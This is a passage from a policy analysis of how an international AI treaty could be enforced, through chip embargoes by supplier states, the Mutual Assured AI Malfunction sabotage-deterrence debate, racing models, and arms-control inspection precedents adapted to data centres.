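The United States will sometimes risk Chinese retaliation, at least when it thinks its lead in AI is at stake. Rhodium Group still expects concern about retaliation to help keep Washington from committing fully to strict controls. A treaty could reduce this problem by fixing the penalties in advance. If both governments had agreed that a confirmed breach would suspend chip deliveries for a year, the suspension would look less like an attack, and the accused state could still cut off rare earths in return but would have a weaker case for doing so.

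### What smaller suppliers could withhold

AI programmes depend on Japan as well as on Dutch lithography machines, Taiwanese chips and Korean memory. Japan dominates the market for photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals used to print circuits, and for the machines that apply them.

| Supplier | What it could withhold | When chip output would suffer | Pressure it would face |
|---|---|---|---|
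| Netherlands | New machines | After a year or more | American parts in the machines; Chinese sales |
| Netherlands | Repairs and spare parts | Within weeks or months | The same |
| Taiwan | Finished chips and packaging | Within weeks | American arms; Chinese military threats; its own economy |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Within weeks or months | American troops; licences for its plants in China |
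| Japan | Photoresists and coating machines | Within months for the chemicals | American troops; Chinese rare earths |

All of these measures restrict new chips, but installed chips would keep running. The United States already has far more chips than it would need for a training run at even the highest proposed ceiling, so an embargo by all four suppliers would not stop it from completing one. An embargo would be much more effective against a state that needed several years of new chips to reach its goal.

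The suppliers have already used much of this power against China. The Dutch have never sold it their most advanced lithography machines, TSMC has stopped making top AI chips for Chinese customers, and American rules have restricted sales of Korean memory since December 2024. The main things suppliers can still withhold are older lithography machines and the engineers who maintain them. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of Cold War export controls and their lessons for China, reports that American officials have pressed the Netherlands and Japan to stop ASML and Tokyo Electron staff from servicing equipment in Chinese plants. Losing that service would hurt the plants within months because the machines need constant maintenance.

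It would also be expensive. Bauerle Danzman reports that nearly 30% of ASML's sales go to Chinese customers. That is close to €10 billion a year. She asks why the Dutch or the Japanese should keep giving up that market while Washington sells exemptions to its own policy. A treaty would give them a better reason to do so than American rivalry with China does, if the same rules applied to American companies.

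China has shown how it might respond. In September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order taking control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory within days, carmakers warned that they would have to stop production, and the Dutch suspended the order in November. After South Korea agreed in 2016 to host an American missile-defence system, China restricted group tours to the country, and the number of Chinese visitors fell by about half the following year.

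Withholding supplies from the United States would be harder still. North American customers provide about three-quarters of TSMC's revenue, and Taiwan relies on American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion. Samsung and SK Hynix could stop selling memory to Nvidia, but the American company Micron makes it too. Washington could also refuse the licences the Korean firms need to bring American equipment into their factories in China. The Dutch company ASML could not keep building its best machines for long without the light sources its subsidiary makes in San Diego.

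President Trump has been willing to use such pressure over unrelated matters. Bauerle Danzman recounts that in March 2026 he threatened to end all trade with Spain because it would not let American forces use joint bases for strikes on Iran. She also reports that American officials have asked South Korea, a close ally, to invest in American data centres as a condition of chip access. A government that depends on the United States for chips and defence would have to be very afraid of an American training run before it tried to stop it with an embargo.

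A supplier's leverage also fades once the supplier uses it. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime labour, Japan tightened controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. The Korean factories kept running, their government paid for domestic alternatives, and Japan eased the controls in 2023. ASML's most advanced machines would take much longer to replace, perhaps a decade or more, but a threat to withhold them would give both great powers a strong reason to start developing their own. Taiwan is already losing some of its leverage as TSMC builds factories in Arizona, partly under American pressure.

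### Coalitions of middle powers

A middle power has some economic or diplomatic weight but cannot dictate terms to the United States or China. Several proposals would have such states act together. At Davos in January 2026, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, urged them to combine instead of negotiating alone with stronger countries. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Alex Amadori and colleagues, proposes that middle powers agree to oppose superintelligence and put economic pressure on states that pursue it. The pressure would grow as more countries joined.

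Nobody else sells machines comparable to ASML's, so its embargo can be effective without other suppliers. But the Dutch government lacks protection from the consequences. Suppose that stopping a breach is worth 20 to each of five middle powers, including the Netherlands, and that the Netherlands acting alone has a 10% chance of stopping it. Its expected benefit is 2, so if it expects losses of 8 from reduced sales and retaliation, it will do nothing. Now suppose that all five acting together have a 25% chance and face total losses of 20. If they share the losses equally, each loses 4 for an expected benefit of 5, so the embargo becomes worthwhile.

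Those numbers are invented, and equal sharing would be the hard part. China or the United States would retaliate mostly against whichever member it thought most likely to give in, so the others would have to compensate that member. The European Union's Anti-Coercion Instrument, adopted in 2023, provides a legal basis for joint retaliation, but the EU did not use it to help the Dutch over Nexperia. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have no comparable arrangement with Europe, and all three would worry about losing American military protection.

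The longest test of a supplier coalition was CoCom, the informal committee through which the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan restricted exports of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. *Hard Then, Harder Now* finds that the list of banned goods kept growing, which made the rules harder to enforce and encouraged suppliers to defect. The Soviet Union got around the rules by smuggling, spying and buying through third countries. In the 1980s, American investigators found that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold it machines for milling quieter submarine propellers. American attempts to punish allied companies caused serious quarrels.

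CoCom still seems to have slowed the Soviet Union down. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export controls, estimated in 1978 that restrictions on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. A delay that long would be very valuable if an AI limit were meant to gain time for safety research. But *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that China is a more capable target, since its firms absorb and improve on foreign technology in ways Soviet firms could not. CoCom's members also shared an enemy and a leader, the United States. A middle-power coalition that wanted to enforce an AI limit evenly would have to be ready to act against the United States.

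Supplier countries would do better to set conditions early than to impose an embargo after a breach. While both great powers still want Dutch machines and Korean memory, the suppliers could insist on registering every new AI chip and sell only to buyers that accept inspection. Buyers might object to these conditions but would be less likely to treat them as an attack. The suppliers could also write into the treaty a duty to halt deliveries after an independent finding of breach, so that no small government would have to make the decision and take the blame alone. The draft from Scher and colleagues would do nearly the reverse by giving the United States and China a veto over Dutch sales.

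## Deterring a great power by threatening to sabotage its AI projects

Withholding chips or trade does not stop a training run that already has its chips, so a government that expected the run to give its rival lasting dominance would want a faster response. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that such a government would turn to sabotage, and that the prospect of sabotage can deter either great power from seeking that dominance. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), echoing mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time.

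### Why a rival would sabotage a bid for dominance

If only one state controlled superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks), it could invent weapons faster than other states could counter them. It might learn to find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or to shoot down incoming missiles, depriving its rivals of their nuclear deterrent. If it instead lost control of the system, people in rival states might die along with its own.

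The most likely route is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research with no people involved. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that works at 100 times human speed. Even if the copies made progress only ten times faster, a decade's worth would take a year, and a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace.

Rivals would probably detect a great power's frontier AI project, because training needs huge data centres and AI companies guard their secrets poorly. They could also disrupt it. No current defence protects an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. A buried one would take three to five times as long to build, raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. A government that understood this would expect to lose its project before completing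 it, so it would not start one.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff already exists, without any treaty. They don't expect it to last decades, and they hope governments will use the time to develop inspections.

The threatened attacks form an escalation ladder: spying, covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting at the bottom gives the other side a chance to stop, and the authors expect that missiles would rarely be necessary.

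They also propose ways to keep a crisis under control. Governments would tell each other which projects they would attack and how, and would improve their cyber forces so that they had options short of missiles. They would build large data centres far from cities, stop smugglers from supplying chips to reckless regimes, and accept inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that run chatbots. They would also agree not to fortify AI sites, on the model of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

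### Prevention instead of retaliation

Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney say this threat is dependable because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, see it coming and tell who launched it, and because enough weapons would survive to devastate the attacker. They find that AI sabotage has few of these features.

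Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that this is the wrong test, because MAIM threatens to stop a rival from building a superintelligence. A state that acts before its rival has a superintelligence doesn't need weapons that can survive one. The rival also doesn't need to know who attacked it, since hackers can ruin a project without being identified. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

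This is a fair answer on those two points, but prevention has a serious weakness of its own. A government that sabotages an AI project has to start the fight itself, in peacetime, against a country that has not yet hurt anyone, whereas one that retaliates has already been attacked and may have little left to lose. The saboteur also puts its own cities at risk if the target has nuclear weapons, which Iran did not have.

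### Red lines that move

A threat is easier to heed if the target knows what would trigger it. Hendrycks has suggested thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research as one red line. He expects a process in which AIs build better AIs to take months, which would leave time to notice and disrupt it.

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis, who helped write the draft superintelligence treaty, objects that automated AI research might move too fast for anyone to respond, and that it is the latest possible red line and leaves the least room for error. A developer could also approach it gradually, handing one research task after another to machines, without taking any step that seemed worth a war. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign intelligence service would know less than they do.

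*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says the world is arguably in the early stages of such a loop, because AI coding agents now play a crucial part in building AI. Since the change is gradual, a government waiting for research to become "fully" automated would have to decide how much human direction could remain at that point.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. They also deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows the exact threshold, but no rival has taken down the American power grid to test it. If talks failed to clarify a line, early acts of sabotage would clarify it.

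But everyone would recognise a national blackout, whereas a data centre running automated research might look from outside like any other busy data centre. Signalling through sabotage also takes time. If progress were ten times faster than before, a rival that spent a month on each of the first three rungs of the ladder would let the project make two and a half years' worth of progress at the old speed before trying the fourth.

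### What intelligence agencies could see

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that either government could follow the other's progress well enough. Chips and data centres are the easiest to watch, but progress also comes from better algorithms, which spies can miss. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for instance, surprised senior American officials and many developers. The United States alone has at least a dozen companies working on frontier models, some spread over several sites.

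A false alarm or a missed threat could be disastrous. China might stockpile chips for a national cloud service, and Washington might mistake this for a secret bid for superintelligence and attack. Or American agencies might overlook a new design until it was too late. Each government would also have a reason to attack first, because it would know that the other might attack on a false alarm. More spying might not reduce the danger, because an agent who can measure a rival's progress can usually steal it too.

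Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, even without MAIM. That is true, but a government that expects sabotage has an extra reason to hide its work. To remedy this, they propose using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis points out that this is circular, because a government needs to see a violation before it can credibly threaten to punish it. The government could avoid this problem by threatening something else, such as ordinary data centres or targets unrelated to AI, but that would be blackmail on a scale with no clear precedent.

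### How reliable sabotage would have to be

Stuxnet probably damaged only about 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. Abecassis expects attacks on AI projects to have similarly partial results, because developers watch training closely and can go back to an earlier saved version. In the tabletop exercises he has taken part in, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, but both projects continued at a slower pace. Wildeford and Delaney add that a government could rebuild a destroyed data centre or move the training elsewhere.

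Partial success matters more here than it would with sanctions. Sanctions try to make cheating cost more than it is worth, while sabotage mainly tries to make it fail. A state will still attempt a forbidden project if

$$(1 - p \times q \times s) \times G > B$$

where G, p and q are the gain and the chances of detection and response, as in the earlier model, B is the cost of trying, and s is the chance that the sabotage works. Suppose that G is 10 and B is 2. The rival then has to stop more than 80% of attempts to deter them. If G is 100, it has to stop more than 98%. Since MAIM assumes that the prize is world domination, it needs sabotage to be almost certain to work, unless the rival also threatens some heavier punishment.

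Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, make a related objection. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as arguing that a state that halts its own programme loses essentially the same thing as a state whose programme is sabotaged, so a state threatened with sabotage might as well try to continue.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state that keeps racing. The state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would leave less for research, and it might avoid the most provocative methods. If it ignored repeated warnings, other governments would at least know what it intended. Delay can also be very useful to a rival that is only slightly behind. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in early 2025, so an attack that delayed the American project by six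 months would have let China catch up.

Although that result is good for China, it would be a poor one for a treaty because both countries would go on building the forbidden system. A treaty meant to stop superintelligence would need the sabotage to keep succeeding for as long as the treaty lasted.

### Preventive attack between nuclear powers

The target can also deter the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney note that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might decide they would rather risk American dominance than nuclear war.

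History offers some support for this. In 1963 the Kennedy administration, which had considered attacking China's nuclear programme, sounded out Moscow about stopping it. The Soviet government wasn't interested, and the United States did not attack, even though China had no nuclear weapons until it tested a bomb the following year. But nuclear powers do sometimes attack each other. In May 2025 India and Pakistan fired missiles and drones at each other's air bases, then agreed to a ceasefire after four days. A single strike on a remote data centre might stay limited too, though neither India nor Pakistan believed that the other was about to become all-powerful.

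In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash examine what might lead a state to attack before a rival gets advanced AI. They rate the danger well below the level that Hendrycks and colleagues assume. The newsletter Import AI summarizes their conclusion as yes, the race makes war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI". Government advisers therefore face an awkward choice, because MAIM can't restrain leaders who don't believe in superintelligence, but persuading them makes a preventive war more likely.

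Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research, and suspect that most policymakers would still dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they think either country might risk war if it could see an intelligence explosion under way, just as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. President Trump, who has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", may need little persuading that the stakes are high.

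How much a government has to fear also depends on whether AI could disarm a nuclear power. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. If Chinese leaders agreed with him, they would have less reason to attack an American project.

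Rehman and colleagues also call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this confuses self-defence with aggression, since the state seeking total dominance is the one coercing everyone else. International law mostly doesn't support their argument. The UN Charter allows self-defence against an armed attack, and many lawyers extend this to an imminent one, but training an AI system is neither. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as governments grasp the danger, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

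In a later review of the whole debate, Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, puts rough odds on it for the case in which the United States leads:

| Step in the argument | Estimated chance, if the earlier steps hold |
|---|---|
| China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | 70% |
| China carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
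| The United States backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |
| All three | About 25% |

These are one analyst's guesses, but even someone who gave each step 80% would expect the whole sequence only about half the time.

### The "suicide region"

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a mathematical reason to doubt that fear alone will restrain either side. In the model, two countries are close to deploying a very powerful AI system. The first to deploy it gets most of the benefit, but a catastrophe would hit both equally. The expected payoffs are

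$$\text{First} = (1 - S)\,\pi V - (1 - \pi)D - I$$

$$\text{Second} = S\,\pi V - (1 - \pi)D$$

where V is now the value of a safe system, π the chance that it is safe, S the share of its value that goes to the loser of the race, D the damage that a catastrophe does to each country, and I the cost of deployment. The damage term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares going first with going second. Going first is better whenever

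$$V > \frac{I}{(1 - 2S)\,\pi}$$

however terrible the catastrophe would be. But going first has a positive expected value only if

$$V > \frac{I + (1 - \pi)D}{(1 - S)\,\pi}$$

Tan calls the gap between these two thresholds the suicide region. If S is 0, π is 0.8, I is 10 and D is 1,000, the region runs from 12.5 to 262.5. If the system is worth 100, a country expects to lose 130 by deploying first and 200 by coming second, so each country rushes to deploy a system that it expects to do more harm than good. Making the catastrophe ten times worse raises the top of the region to about 2,500 and leaves the bottom at 12.5.

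Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that holds back can expect to survive, an outcome with a payoff of zero in the model. A first strike is then worthwhile only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where π is now the chance that the strike disarms the enemy. The damage D does affect this decision, so more destructive weapons make each side more cautious.

With S at 0, this nuclear threshold equals the top of the suicide region. The contrast therefore comes entirely from what happens to a country that waits. Tan assumes that waiting leads to peace in a nuclear crisis, but that in an AI race the rival then deploys an equally risky system. If both countries could count on each other to wait, the prospect of catastrophe would deter them in the AI case as well. Tan cites a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the choice countries face before a race begins. In that model,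 cooperation is stable if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first.

The assumption that the winner takes nearly everything also matters. In the example, if the winner had to hand over just under 49% of the benefit, the countries would deploy only when doing so benefited them jointly. But a country about to become all-powerful would struggle to convince anyone that it would share. The problem can get worse if each government trusts its own system more than its rival's. If each thinks its own has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, each would deploy even a worthless system to keep the other from going first.

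The players in Tan's model also cannot sabotage each other, so the model does not test MAIM directly. To add sabotage, suppose that each country could stop the other's deployment nine times out of ten, that a stopped country still bore the cost I, and that sabotage was free and provoked no retaliation.

| | Each expects the other to deploy | Each trusts the other to wait |
|---|---|---|
| No sabotage | 12.5 | 262.5 |
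| Sabotage works 90% of the time | 125 | 375 |

The figures show how valuable the system must be before a country does better by deploying it first. Very effective sabotage raises that threshold a good deal, but trust that the other side will wait raises it more and requires no attacks. Catastrophe still cancels out in the left-hand column, because each country faces the same chance that the other's deployment will get through.

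Inspections could provide some of that trust. Tan finds that reliable monitoring lets a country be careful while its rival is far behind. Near the end of the race, monitoring can have the opposite effect, because a country that sees its rival about to succeed may deploy an unsafe system of its own in self-defence. MAIM would give that country the option of sabotage instead, which would be safer if it worked and did not start a war.

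### What the threat would do for a treaty

A government that threatens sabotage is protecting itself, so its red lines may differ from a treaty's. Suppose the strictest proposed ceiling were in force and an American company trained a model slightly above it. The model would be weaker than many that already exist, and China would hardly risk a war over it. China might be much more alarmed by a new algorithm that made a legal training run ten times as effective. The draft treaty's clause on Protective Actions is meant to tie force to agreed rules, but each government would still decide for itself whether a breach was worth an attack.

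A treaty could make the threat clearer, though. Abecassis would draw the red line earlier, at chip production or at the gathering of enough chips in one place to train a frontier system. Inspectors can see both long before anyone has a dangerous model. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that verification could support earlier red lines, and they describe the threat of sabotage as one of the supports for enforceable agreements.

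A threat to attack is less believable the earlier in an AI project the line is drawn. Few leaders would bomb a nuclear power's half-built data centre because it might one day train something dangerous. They might well bomb a working one if the system inside was about to become superintelligent, but by then they could have only weeks to find out and act. A state enforcing an early line would have to rely mostly on milder responses, such as withholding chips, and hold sabotage in reserve in case the other state kept going.

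The threat also restrains the leading country more than the one behind. Delaney assumes that the United States is ahead and China does the sabotaging. The United States would have little reason to attack a weaker Chinese project unless it had stopped its own and feared being overtaken. If China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, the United States would probably escalate, so Delaney expects that China would have to offer to slow down too. That bargain would limit China as much as fear of American sabotage would.

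Protecting AI sites could upset this balance. If the United States buried its data centres or spread its training over many places, China might no longer be able to stop an American project, while Chinese projects stayed exposed. Chinese leaders might then attack before construction was finished. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn that if AI developers became good at resisting hackers and saboteurs, missiles would be the only threat left, and a mistaken belief about one data centre could start a nuclear war. They also expect better algorithms and distributed training to make large data centres unnecessary eventually, so this kind of deterrence could only delay dangerous AI.

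Two of the RAND critics have since moved towards nearly the opposite policy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI ecosystem more resilient, so that the United States could deter AI-fuelled conflict without interrupting its own progress. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Countries that could ride out a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to panic and attack. But resilience does nothing to stop a system that its own makers can't control, and it would make sabotage less effective for enforcing a treaty.

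As part of the same strategy, Hendrycks and colleagues want AI companies to protect their models from terrorists and criminals, but MAIM depends on foreign governments being able to break in. A company that leaves its systems vulnerable to Chinese intelligence can hardly be sure that nobody else will exploit the same weakness.

To make this threat, a state would need excellent intelligence on its rival's projects, the means to damage them and enough nuclear weapons to discourage reprisals. Only the United States, China and perhaps Russia have all three. Russia might be the most dangerous of these states because its AI industry is weak, so it has less to lose from a general halt. Hendrycks and Khoja think that such a country might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

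Other governments would have to persuade one of these three to act for them. Brazil or Indonesia would lose as much as China if an American system escaped human control, but the US government would have no reason to fear sabotage from either.

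## Inspections that rival great powers accept from each other

From 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's officers inspect their missile bases. No coalition could have forced inspectors on either country, as one did on Iraq, but each accepted them in exchange for inspecting the other's bases. A government that can inspect its rival's data centres in the same way has less reason to sabotage them on suspicion.

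Rival powers don't need a court to enforce mutual inspections. If one side turns inspectors away, the other will do the same, and both will lose information they want. Each will therefore keep admitting inspectors as long as it values what it learns more than it minds what it reveals. Reciprocity also limits what either side can demand, because each must accept the same inspections itself. The Reagan administration had called for inspections of any site at any time. When Soviet negotiators said in 1987 that they would accept this, American officials pictured Soviet officers touring American weapons plants and dropped the demand.

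### Missile inspections from 1988 to 2020

The United States and the Soviet Union began carrying out the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty by exchanging lists of missiles, launchers and sites. According to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001), there were 133 sites in the Soviet Union and 31 in the United States. Both sides started checking the lists on 1 July 1988. After that, each side could make up to 20 short-notice visits a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five. A team gave at least 16 hours' notice of its arrival but named the base only after landing, and its hosts then had nine hours to take the team there.

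Inspectors also watched crews destroy the missiles. The inspections ended in 2001, eighteen years before the treaty collapsed. By then the Americans had carried out 851, and the Soviet Union and its successor states 540. Both sides had equal rights, but there was more to inspect on the Soviet side.

Visits were not enough for the factories, so up to 30 inspectors from each country lived permanently near one of the other's plants, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, and checked what left it. Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and still made the SS-25, which was legal but had a very similar first stage. The Americans therefore installed an X-ray machine to look inside the missile canisters. In March 1990 the Soviets sent some missiles out without letting the Americans X-ray them, the United States protested, and the two sides agreed on procedures. *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*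 describes how officials at the plant also had to negotiate equal treatment for the inspectors in the two towns.

The United States and the Soviet Union each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. The Soviet Union also agreed to open the roofs of its SS-25 shelters within six hours of a request, up to six times a year, so that American satellites could count the launchers.

The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), in force from 1994 to 2009, extended inspections to long-range weapons. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* lists nine types of inspection under it. Its successor, New START, took effect in 2011 with a simpler system that allowed each side 18 visits a year. Both countries used all 18 in the first year, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*.

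New START's data exchange is the closest model for a register of AI chips. Every missile and bomber had its own identifying number, and Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new missile left the factory (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation). By 2020 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 19,852 notifications (Federation of American Scientists, *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*). The inspections let each side compare a sample of the other's declarations with what inspectors found on site. Edward Warner, a US negotiator, told the Senate that this would deter cheating because each side would know the other could find discrepancies (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*).

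### New START's suspension and expiry

Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed. The Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance* (2021) still gave the total as 328 inspections a year later. When the United States tried to restart them in 2022, Russia refused, complaining that Western sanctions kept its own inspectors from reaching the United States. In February 2023 President Putin suspended the treaty over American support for Ukraine but promised to respect its limits, as NTI's *The End of New START* recounts. The State Department (2025) considered the suspension legally invalid and reported that Russia had also stopped sending notifications, data updates and information from missile tests. The United States responded by withholding its own data and barring Russian inspectors.

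A war unrelated to the treaty thus ended an exchange that both countries had found useful for decades. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* that each country's forces had long been "laid bare to the other side". An AI agreement with China would face the same danger whenever Washington sold arms to Taiwan.

The limits stayed in force after the inspections stopped. American agencies detected no large breach, but satellites can't count the warheads inside a missile, so the State Department could no longer confirm that Russia was within the limit of 1,550. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* cites an American report that Russia may have exceeded the limit by a small number during parts of 2024. Small violations would have changed little, since both countries already had enough warheads to destroy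 each other. A small violation of an AI limit might matter much more, because one forbidden training run could be enough to produce the system the treaty was meant to prevent.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year without verification. President Trump at first liked the idea, but on the day the treaty expired he called for a new and better one instead, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026). Lewis and Stein, in *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When the six months were up, a source said that Moscow and Washington were not talking at all (Kommersant, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

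On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

The Federation of American Scientists considers it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will tour each other's territory any time soon, and suggests that states instead cooperate to make satellite monitoring more effective. That could work for silos and bombers, but for AI it would reveal the size of a data centre and not what its chips were doing. China has never accepted a limit on its nuclear arms, but it has some experience of reciprocal inspection. A 1997 agreement with Russia and three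 Central Asian states limits troops near their borders and lets the parties check compliance.

### Why nobody has used the chemical weapons challenge inspection

On paper, the Chemical Weapons Convention has the strongest inspection rule that great powers have accepted. Under Article IX, any member can demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The convention's 41-member Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and can do so only if three-quarters of all its members (31) vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. China or the United States would therefore need the votes of 31 other governments to block an inspection of its own territory, whereas under MIRI's draft AI agreement either could block one alone.

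The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997, and no state has ever requested a challenge inspection. Accusers have several reasons to hold back. A convincing request would reveal what their intelligence agencies know and perhaps how they know it. The accused gets at least 12 hours' warning before the inspectors land and can then keep them outside the site for up to 108 hours, although they may watch the exits. If the inspectors found nothing after this five-day delay, the accused could claim to be innocent. It could also demand an inspection of the accuser's chemical plants.

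Governments usually choose a milder procedure than a challenge inspection. In October 2021, 45 states used another part of Article IX to send Russia formal questions about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and Russia sent questions back. A state that doesn't get a satisfactory answer within 60 days can ask for a special session of all the members. Each time governments choose the milder procedure, requesting a challenge inspection looks more like an extreme accusation, which makes the next government less willing to do it.

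American law adds another obstacle, because the 1998 act that implements the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. The convention contains no such exception, and any other state could cite the American one to justify keeping inspectors out. The challenge inspection may deter cheating even if it is never used, as its supporters say, but nobody knows whether a great power would let the inspectors in.

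An AI agreement would do better to copy the inspection quotas of the missile treaties. New START allowed each side a set number of inspections a year, and neither had to accuse the other of a violation to use them. An AI agreement could keep a challenge procedure for emergencies, but it would have to be much faster than the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under that timetable, the two-day training run in the earlier example could be over before the inspectors got inside.

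### Nuclear safeguards for some

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty sets unequal rules for its members. Those without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency check all their nuclear material. Most have also accepted an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit further locations with 24 hours' notice, or sometimes two. The five recognised nuclear powers each volunteer a list of civilian facilities, and the agency inspects only a few of them. It would learn little by checking whether a state that already has hundreds of bombs is diverting fuel from a power station.

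The voluntary lists were a concession to other industrial countries. West Germany and Japan worried that inspections would burden their nuclear companies and expose their commercial secrets while American competitors avoided them. In 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civilian plants to inspection as well.

The nuclear powers can stay mostly outside this system because the treaty lets them keep their weapons, but an AI ceiling would apply to everyone. If the United States and China listed only harmless data centres for inspection, inspectors would not visit the ones most likely to exceed it.

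### What inspectors could check in a data centre

A data centre can switch from legal to forbidden work within minutes by loading different software, whereas a missile doesn't change between visits. Suppose a country has 200 declared data centres and is cheating at one of them. If inspectors visited 18 of them at random each year, the quota under New START, they would have a 9% chance of visiting that site in a given year, and they might still arrive when it was doing legal work. Data centres need something closer to the permanent monitoring at the Votkinsk missile factory.

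Scher and Thiergart divide the work into finding the chips, checking that known chips are not running a large training job, and checking that a model submitted for safety tests is the one its developer uses. Inspectors could start looking for the chips now.

For the second, they propose "compute accounting". A data centre records every job, inspectors confirm as many jobs as they can, and the operator must then show that the remaining chip time is too little for a violation. How well this works depends on the ceiling. If 10,000 H100s run for 30 days and inspectors can account for all but 3.3% of their time, the unexplained time is enough for about 4 × 10^23 operations. At that rate, the unexplained operations would exceed the strictest proposed ceiling, 10^24, within three months, but would take almost two centuries to reach the loosest, 10^27.

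Another method is to slow the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, but chips that answer users' questions mostly send out text. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. One such group would need about 500 years to reach the laxest ceiling, so this method would prevent a training run of that size. But a group of H100s could reach the strictest ceiling in six months, so under that limit inspectors would also have to check what each group was doing.

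*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies six methods that could each provide separate evidence of compliance. It recommends using several at once, so that anyone cheating would have to defeat them all.

| Method | What it offers | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports of any breach that staff know about | Could start now, but depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
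| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts of what a site does | Could start now, but good liars may pass |
| National intelligence | Signs of hidden sites and undeclared work | In use, but other countries find the results hard to check |
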